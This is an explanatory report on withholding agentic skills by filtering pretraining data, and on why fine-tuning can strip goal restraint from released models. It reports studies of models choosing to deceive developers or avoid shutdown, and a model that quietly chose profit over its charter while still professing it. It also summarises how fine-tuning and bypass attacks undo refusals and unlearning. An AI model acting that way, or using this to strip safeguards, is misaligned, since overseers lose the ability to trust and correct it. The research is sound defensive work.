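# Filtering pretraining data to withhold agentic capabilities from AI models

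## What does it mean to withhold agentic skills by filtering pretraining data?

Filtering pretraining data means removing selected material from the text an AI language model first learns from, so that the model never learns what that material teaches. The best-documented experiments concern biology that could help someone build a weapon. A further proposal would extend the method from facts to agentic skills, which let an AI system complete long tasks on its own by planning, using tools and correcting errors.

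A model without the skills to act for long on its own could do less, whatever goals somebody later trained into it. The usual alternative to withholding these skills is to train the model towards goal restraint, a tendency to pursue limited goals by limited means instead of maximising an outcome. But if developers then publish the model's parameters, outsiders can train the restraint out again.

### The stages of training

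A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It picks up language, facts and a good deal of general ability. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. On a smaller scale, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data and code for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, first learned from about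 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

The next stage is midtraining, or annealing, which is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality or specialised data. *OctoThinker* (2025) mentions a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) found no standard definition and used the term for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general text. In its experiments on models of up to one billion parameters, the gains were largest in code and mathematics, which differ most from ordinary web pages. Adding 20% code to the mix cut the largest model's prediction error on Python, measured after later fine-tuning, from 2.17 to 1.89, but had almost no effect on school mathematics. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens at this stage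 and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for the next one. A filter that covers only the main corpus would therefore miss a stage at which developers add data concentrated on particular skills.

Post-training is everything done to the model after the earlier training stages and before release. Ettinger and colleagues trained the model first to imitate demonstrations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a checker rewards successful attempts. Post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the earlier stages. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would have cost $2.75 million.

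How much post-training really adds is a matter of dispute. On one view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and post-training merely brings them to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the idea a measurable form. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use the weights:

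C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

A low value means that the model already contains most of what the task needs. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Models fresh from pretraining could reach the best scores, but only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training shortened those programs by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that it makes it easier to reach performance that pretraining has already made possible.

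### Why a release cannot be recalled

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, block accounts or replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because every copy keeps working without the developer's consent. The owner of a copy can also switch off any external filter that came with it.

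In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close one that is already open. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging a release this way gives a developer more time beforehand, but after the release only what training has put into the weights, or kept out of them, still matters.

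Open release also has large benefits, including independent research, private use on local machines and competition, so "do not release" is not a satisfying answer for many developers. The stakes of release rise as models become more capable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months.

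### Knowledge, skills and propensities

A developer might want a model to lack a piece of knowledge, such as which viral vectors carry genes into cells that do not divide, or a skill, such as working out why an unfamiliar program crashes and repairing it. A model demonstrates a skill by performing a task, and the skill carries over to cases the model has never seen. A propensity, such as a readiness to help with a crime, is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it knows or is able to do.

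*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and knowledge and skill both fall under what it can do. Abilities and tendencies both affect results. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that communicates very well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. Goal restraint similarly limits what a model does with abilities it still has.

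Filtering works better on some of these than on others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it builds durable safeguards when it removes entire scientific or engineering domains, but not when it targets a simple propensity such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, the central experiment on filtering biology, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which a filter can find and remove, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant. It is unclear where skills, especially agentic skills, fit in this distinction.

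Agentic capability is the ability to carry out a task over many steps by planning, using tools and correcting errors. In practice, an AI agent is a model plus scaffolding, the software that gives it memory, a browser or a command line. Long-horizon planning is the part of this ability needed to reach distant goals, such as finishing a software project that takes several days. It involves choosing and ordering many steps in advance, keeping track of them, and revising the order when one fails.

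Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025), a benchmark for this ability, requires more than one running copy, and the replication must also persist and work across different computing environments. Copying a file is easy, but preparing an unfamiliar machine and recovering when the installation fails draw on general agentic capability.

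### The argument for withholding skills

The proposal comes down to four premises and a conclusion that rests on them.

1. Anyone who holds released weights can retrain them.
2. Retraining can remove restraint cheaply.
3. It costs more to teach a model knowledge that it never learned than to bring back knowledge that it has but does not show.
4. Agentic skills resemble knowledge in this respect.
5. So withholding agentic skills may outlast restraint.

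Nobody disputes the first premise. Casper and colleagues conclude from it that an outsider can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. The second premise has broad evidence behind it for refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, and all of them lost their refusals to at least one method while largely keeping their general abilities. Goal restraint, though, is a broader propensity than refusal.

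The third premise rests on a finding by Jain and others, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that fine-tuning typically lays a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little further training removes the wrapper, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to supply that too. In the terms of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, C(T_δ | θ) would be small for a suppressed ability and large for an absent one, although they did not measure any filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models and found that they withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards.

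Tse and colleagues put the premise more strongly, writing that a capability a model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". This is true, but a user can still teach the model the capability from scratch or supply the missing facts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models scored close to unfiltered ones.

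Premise 4 is the least tested. The biology experiments don't directly support it, because O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on multiple-choice questions and skipped instruction training, reasoning that such tests don't require a model to act as an agent. There are also reasons to doubt that planning can be filtered the way biology can. Keywords can identify dangerous biology, but planning has no vocabulary of its own and appears in recipes, repair manuals, bug reports and novels. It is also closely tied to abilities that customers want. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful capabilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, and their example, attack and defence in computer security, is narrower than planning. They also leave open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that looks harmless. If so, a model might still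 learn to plan even if a filter removed every document about agents.

Some evidence also supports the premise. Liu and colleagues found that midtraining helped only where its data matched the later task, which suggests that at least some skills depend on material that a developer could identify and leave out. But they measured prediction error in small models, which is very different from measuring success at a hundred-step task.

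The conclusion requires only that withheld skills are harder to restore than restraint is to remove. Sources differ on how important it is. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. The risks they list are misuse by people and accidents, such as safeguards wearing away when somebody fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose.

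### Durability as a cost

The durability of a safeguard, or its tamper resistance, is the amount of data, compute, money and skill an attacker who has the model's weights needs to undo it. Durability is a matter of degree, with no natural threshold at which a model becomes safe. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that co-led the *Deep Ignorance* biology experiments, distinguishes resistance from robustness in a blog post about them. It does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data and hopes only to stop attackers who have little of it.

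Public accounts can obscure how much further training a filtered model was tested against. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper, who co-wrote the paper, says the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training. In the paper, he and O'Brien call the amount of fine-tuning they tried "not a very large amount" in absolute terms.

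Researchers use several units to measure the resources an attack requires. The table applies them to one attack, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own filtered models on biology papers to see whether the missing knowledge would return.

| Unit | What it counts | Attack by O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates to the weights, each after a small batch of text | About 10,000 |
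| Tokens | Text that the attacker trains on, repeats included | 305 million |
| Compute | Processor time | About 17 hours on two H200 chips |
| Money | Hardware, data and labour | About $70 for hardware |
| Access to data | Whether the attacker can get suitable material at all | 24,453 specialist documents |

The hardware figure applies the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for the older H100 chip. It shows that even a large number of training steps can be a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more. They expect data to be the main obstacle, since the benchmark project that produced the documents and test questions cost over $200,000. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would slow an attacker down. For agentic skills, the equivalent data would be trajectories,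 which are full records of an agent's steps on a task. If those are free to download, the attacker avoids the largest expense.

The difficulty of restoring a withheld skill also depends on who is trying. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. They stress that these groups interact: one professional team can strip a safeguard and publish the result, and ordinary users then need only download it. The protection therefore depends on how hard the skill is to restore for whoever can do it most easily and is willing to share the result. Attackers also never need to put more resources into restoring a skill than it would take to obtain an equally capable model that already has it. If such a model is free to download, filtering another one adds very little protection.

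## Why is restraint in a model's goals hard to lock into released weights?

The argument for withholding skills depends on the claim that outsiders can train restraint out of a released model with few resources. Most of the evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests, which researchers have trained and attacked far more often than goal restraint. This evidence covers several safeguards, all of which developers add after pretraining.

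### How the safeguards work

Refusal training is the simplest method. The developer trains the model to imitate polite refusals of harmful requests, or shows it pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the refusal. Neither procedure targets what the model knows about the subject of those requests.

Many unlearning methods work on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) came out in 2024 together with the biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues later used. On text from the forget domain (the subject to be unlearned), RMU pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction. On text from the retain domain (everything the model should keep), it penalises any departure from the original activations. The later layers therefore receive something close to noise when the unwanted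 subject comes up, and normal signals otherwise.

Circuit breaking has the same two parts but no random target. It trains the model so that its activations on forget-domain text are orthogonal (at right angles) to the ones that text originally produced. O'Brien and colleagues applied it at six layers, using small sets of added weights called low-rank adapters. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, in which an automated adversary searches for changes to the activations that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model is trained to behave well despite them. This is meant to suppress abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

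Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) rehearses the fine-tuning attack itself. In each round, the developer's program simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights to make the next simulated attack less successful. In simplified form, training minimises

L(θ) = E[ H(attack(θ)) ] + λ R(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, H measures how far the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and E averages over the simulated attacks. R measures damage to ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much that damage counts. A related method, SEAM, tries to make attacks backfire. It trains the model until the weight changes that would improve it at harmful tasks oppose those that would improve it at harmless ones, so that an attacker who teaches the first damages the second.

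### How they fare

According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier studies consistently undid such safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned models with circuit breaking on WikiText, a harmless collection of Wikipedia articles. The suppressed biology knowledge soon came back, whether or not the models had also had latent adversarial training. The same fine-tuning left models with filtered pretraining data unchanged. Someone who adapted a circuit-broken model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Hossain and colleagues cite similar findings that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals and that harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

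O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is resource-intensive and delicate to run, and earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. A later study suggests that there are easier ways around it than fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied TAR and SEAM to models of one to eight billion parameters, then tried two known methods of bypassing refusals without further training. On one benchmark, the stronger method raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for the largest SEAM model and from 5% to 26% for the largest TAR model. With ordinary refusal training alone, the share rose from 13% to 85%. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, since Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the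 attack succeeded. They conclude that both safeguards leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model, where an attacker can still reach it.

### The wrapper account

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) offers an explanation for this pattern. In tasks with explicitly defined procedures, fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities and typically added a thin wrapper that made them look changed. When the model was fine-tuned again on a task where the hidden capability was useful, it began using that capability after only a few updates. The paper warned that a developer could remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task, much as later happened with WikiText.

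*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a more recent theory of the reversal itself. It derives a formula that splits the change in a model's alignment score at each update into two parts. The "driving force" depends on the new training data. The "rebound force" depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrowly its probability is concentrated on particular answers. The reversal is stronger when that concentration is narrower, so training a model very hard towards a few approved responses may not make them last.

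Both accounts describe the training methods used so far, and neither shows that every method must produce a wrapper. But an attacker may need very little data to remove goal restraint, even if it goes deeper than a wrapper. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop working once a result is good enough. To be useful, the model must still plan, use tools and recognise better results, so it keeps almost everything it would need to pursue the best possible result. The attacker only has to change whether the model stops or keeps going, because it already has the skills to continue.

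### Can filtering produce restraint?

If training added at the end is shallow, a developer could try to instil good conduct earlier by removing examples of bad conduct from the pretraining corpus. Early results were discouraging. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a finished model. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5, pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it, and gave each model the usual safety training. At that point, almost none of the attacks succeeded on any of the models. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and attacked them again. The table shows the results for each choice of pretraining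 data. Each row after the second adds to the one before.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text, rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to attack, but adding text about harm and how to respond to it helped. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that never sees harmful material does not learn how to handle it. The safest subset also covered fewer facts and was less varied, which could explain some of the difference.

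Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar effect and proposed a mechanism. A network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions in its activations, so concepts share directions. For a concept i with direction v_i, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept j:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, for j ≠ i

In a toy network, concepts that were rare in the training data were highly entangled with other concepts, and adding more examples separated them. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore not represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so suppressing it would disturb those concepts too.

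To test this on language models, Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a growing share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Before further training, the model with 10% of its data from 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean data, scoring 49.5 out of 100 on one test compared with 41.4. After both were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the mixed model was less toxic, scoring 27.5 compared with 38.9 for the clean one. The gap was much smaller when the models were trained only to imitate good answers.

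They also ran automated attacks designed to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 82% of the time on the mixed model and 80% on the clean one. Steering the models strongly away from toxicity by shifting their activations lowered these rates to 38.5% and 46%, so the toxic data helped only in combination with a later safeguard. Beyond about 10%, adding more toxic data made steering less effective.

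### Knowledge and propensities

These findings seem to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore attacked one filtered and one unfiltered model from Maini and colleagues. They fine-tuned each for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered models were only slightly more resistant on average, and they were substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of compliance. Circuit breaking did protect these models against the attacks, including fine-tuning, even though it failed on WikiText.

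O'Brien and colleagues proposed that a model needs to see harm in order to resist it when the harm is a propensity, but not when it is precise knowledge. On this view, a filter can remove the few documents that teach a scientific fact, but a model can pick up toxicity or compliance from almost anywhere, including a short fine-tuning run. They list "aligning with a particular set of principles" among the propensities, and goal restraint seems to belong there too.

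The hypothesis fits the results but remains a conjecture, because the experiments differed in other ways. The biology models had four times as many parameters as those from Maini and colleagues and no instruction training. They were also tested on whether they answered correctly, while the models from Maini and colleagues were tested on whether they were willing to help. A direct test would filter a body of knowledge and a propensity from the same corpus and attack both in the same way.

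### Adding text that shapes dispositions

More recent work has concentrated on adding text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and had them choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown, in 4,174 scenarios. On the main set of scenarios, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the figure to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%. The improvement carried over to scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

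Filtering can therefore shift a propensity, contrary to a strict reading of the hypothesis, although adding good examples shifted it further. That effect also lasted through some later training. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. These rates barely changed when Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code.

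The results were different when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful data, which consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and every model here did. None of the pretraining mixtures gave consistent protection. A disposition instilled in pretraining might survive an owner who adapts the model carelessly, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to survive an attacker.

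Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of goal restraint in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can either hire the cheapest crew every time, which maximises profit, or follow a charter of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions cost. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents describing clerks who follow the charter. After general instruction training, they showed it 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice. When they tested it on cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, although the charter's choice cost about one and a half times as much on average.

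They repeated the experiment, except that they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often the more it cost. Yet in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer or buyer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change.

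The same treatment also worked in the other direction, but less strongly. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose profit 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after training on data in which 2% of examples favoured the charter. The restrained motive may have been more fragile than the profit motive, although Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

Developers cannot demonstrate every situation in which a model should hold back, so the model has to apply its principles to new ones. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the final examples, the earlier charter documents raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. In another model, these documents increased charter-following by 34% when the last stage of training used demonstrations, but by only 8% when it used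 reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

Other groups report better results. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) refers to a large body of recent work in which adding synthetic data before post-training made models more robustly aligned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tries to instil compassion, also found that documents worked better than examples of instructions and answers. According to Baines and colleagues, Anthropic found that documents about its model's principles improved behaviour in tests of agents and that the effect could persist through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers probably have better methods than the public ones they tested.

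### The case for tamper-resistant training

This evidence makes it likely that an outsider can easily remove restraint from today's models, but it does not prove that restraint must always be easy to remove. Each failure concerns a particular method, usually tested on a small model, and no theorem rules out a better method. The attacks simulated during training have also been short. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while a real attacker can easily run thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies training against larger simulated attacks.

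Some defenses have partly succeeded. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, TAR held up much better than SEAM. They also included one of the bypass methods in training, which reduced the attacks' success by 10% to 20%. Developers can combine this training with other safeguards.

Starting safety training during pretraining may also help. Maini and colleagues marked harmful passages with a special tag and had the model avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time if the model had learned the tag during pretraining, and about 30% if it had learned the tag only during fine-tuning. They did not test whether this advantage holds when an attacker trains the model directly against it.

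Tamper-resistant training could also cover cases that filtering cannot. A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made this harder for models. An attacker could still defeat that protection by fine-tuning the model first, but someone who only writes prompts could not.

The decisive experiment on goal restraint would train an agent to stop once its result is good enough on a long task, then measure how much data and compute an attacker needs to make it maximise instead. Tice et al. and Baines et al. measured single choices. Their models did not have to keep to a limited goal while making plans, meeting obstacles and finding chances to do more than they were asked.

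## How is a subject kept out of pretraining, and what does the model then lack?

Safeguards added after pretraining leave most of a model's knowledge in place. To keep a subject out from the start, a developer has to identify the material that teaches it. The developer can then delete whole documents or single words, confine what the model learns from the material to parameters that can be erased, or train the model against the subject during pretraining. Researchers have tried all of these methods on biology, medicine and similar subjects, mostly with small models.

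### Filtering documents

O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million web documents to check, too many to examine closely, so they built their biology filter in two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of keywords. To make the list, a language model extracted scientific terms from 15,231 papers on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then confirmed that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went into the training data without further checks.

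The second stage is a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each document that the keywords flagged, and the filter discards those that score above a threshold. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in a lecture or an exam. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the classifier's training data.

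A developer can also skip the classifier and discard every document the keywords flag. The "strong" filter did this, removing 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier on the midtraining data, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Even if both the keyword and classifier stages had been applied to all the data, building and running the filter would have added only 0.83% to the training compute.

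Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the target documents that it removes, and precision is the share of the removed documents that really belong to the target:

recall = target documents removed / all target documents

precision = target documents removed / all documents removed

On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, meaning that it missed 2% of the documents it should have flagged, and 56% of those it did flag were harmless. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 teach the unwanted subject. The table compares how a filter with these scores and a hypothetical, more selective one would perform on that corpus.

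| | Keyword list | More selective filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 90% |
| Precision | 44% | 80% |
| Target documents removed | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Target documents missed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 12,500 | 2,250 |

The selective filter spares about 10,000 harmless documents but misses five times as many target documents. The better choice depends on how valuable the harmless documents are and how few target documents a model needs to learn the subject.

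Precision also depends on how common the target is. Target documents made up more than a third of the test set, but probably a much smaller share of the real corpus. If their true share was 1%, a list that caught 98% of them while removing 8.42% of all documents had a precision of only about 12%.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of scoring documents. The cheapest searched for the names of dangerous things, and one of the most expensive gave a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written rules about what to flag. To compare them, they used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

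F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running the large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small one. They also tried adding the large model as a second step, but models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons test than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because they had calculated the F1 scores on synthetic documents, which differ from real web pages. A classifier's test score therefore may not reliably predict how well it will work as a filter.

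### Filtering tokens

Harmful and harmless text often appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how often this happens with medicine, their harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. About 23% of the documents in their web corpus contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a classifier flagged as medical, half of the tokens were about something else. A document filter must therefore discard a lot of non-medical text or let many medical passages through.

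Rathi and Radford first needed examples labelled token by token to filter individual tokens. They got these from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They had other language models describe the features of an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model and pick out the roughly 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded very strongly to it. Neighbouring tokens then counted if any medical feature responded to them at all, so that the filter would catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

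Processing the whole corpus this way would have been too expensive, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" can depend on what comes before or after it. Its F1 score on web documents was 0.89.

They then tested two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's context, but the model is not trained to predict them. Removal skips that training too, and replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from their presence in the context, which removal prevents.

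In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. Filtering was about ten times less effective, by Rathi and Radford's measure, when it began 40% of the way through pretraining rather than at the start. Cleaning only the midtraining data would therefore probably have little effect.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

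If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns. At each training step, a gradient determines the direction and size of the change to every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the data.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training data into three groups:

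- Text that clearly belongs to the subject passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved parameters.
- Clearly harmless text trains the other parameters while the reserved ones are switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Uncertain text trains all the parameters in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method's main advantage is that it can handle the uncertain text through an effect called absorption. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this by trying to remove Spanish from small models trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they erased the reserved parameters, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary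 model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

They then removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any level of general performance, this model had less biology knowledge than models trained with either of two document filters. The removal reduced general performance as much as wasting about 5% of the training compute would.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives each subject its own small module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. After a single training run, a developer can switch off any combination of modules, whereas filtering requires a new run for each version of the model. The developer could, for example,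 offer the virology module only to trusted researchers. Before an open-weight release, it would have to delete the unwanted modules, since users could otherwise switch them back on.

When every training document had a label, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering. Roland and colleagues then left half of the data unlabelled. An ordinarily trained model would need 60% of its training compute to match the GRAM model's prediction error on the unwanted subjects, and 85% to match the filtered model's, so GRAM removed more. This could make GRAM useful for withholding agentic skills, which are hard to label.

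Gradient routing can also target behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a detector to find examples of unintended behaviour during reinforcement learning, and lets only removable parameters learn from them.

### Training against the subject

A filtered model receives no training signal about the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, supply one by using some of the discarded documents as negative examples. They again chose medicine as the subject and first removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the discarded documents. In simplified form, this step changes the model's weights θ as follows:

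θ ← θ + c η ∇ℓ(θ)

Here ℓ is the model's error in predicting the medical text, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of an ordinary training step, and c sets how strong the suppression is relative to it (5 in most runs and 3 in the largest). Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus, so it reduces the error.

Glarou and Jaggi tested models of about one billion parameters on medical questions, using an error measure that rises as a model assigns lower probability to the correct answers. Compared with training on unfiltered data, filtering alone raised this error by 1.27, and filtering plus suppression raised it by 4.09. The corresponding increases on biology questions were 0.44 and 0.59, while error on general text barely changed. Suppression also made the missing knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning.

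However, a high error before an attack does not show that the knowledge is gone. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations, to the filtered model after pretraining. RMU raised the medical error by 4.69, more than suppression did, but fine-tuning reversed this increase much more easily than the one from suppression.

Training a model on false information has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to include errors and added them to the midtraining data of a filtered model. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the model's score rose on several tests where the aim was to lower it. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

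### What filtered models lack

O'Brien and colleagues tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt listed four options and the model picked one. In the cloze test, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each option without the others in the prompt, and counted the most probable as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The table shows the results before any attack.

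| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, cloze | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| Biology, multiple choice | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Biology, easily guessed questions | 73% | 49% | 57% |
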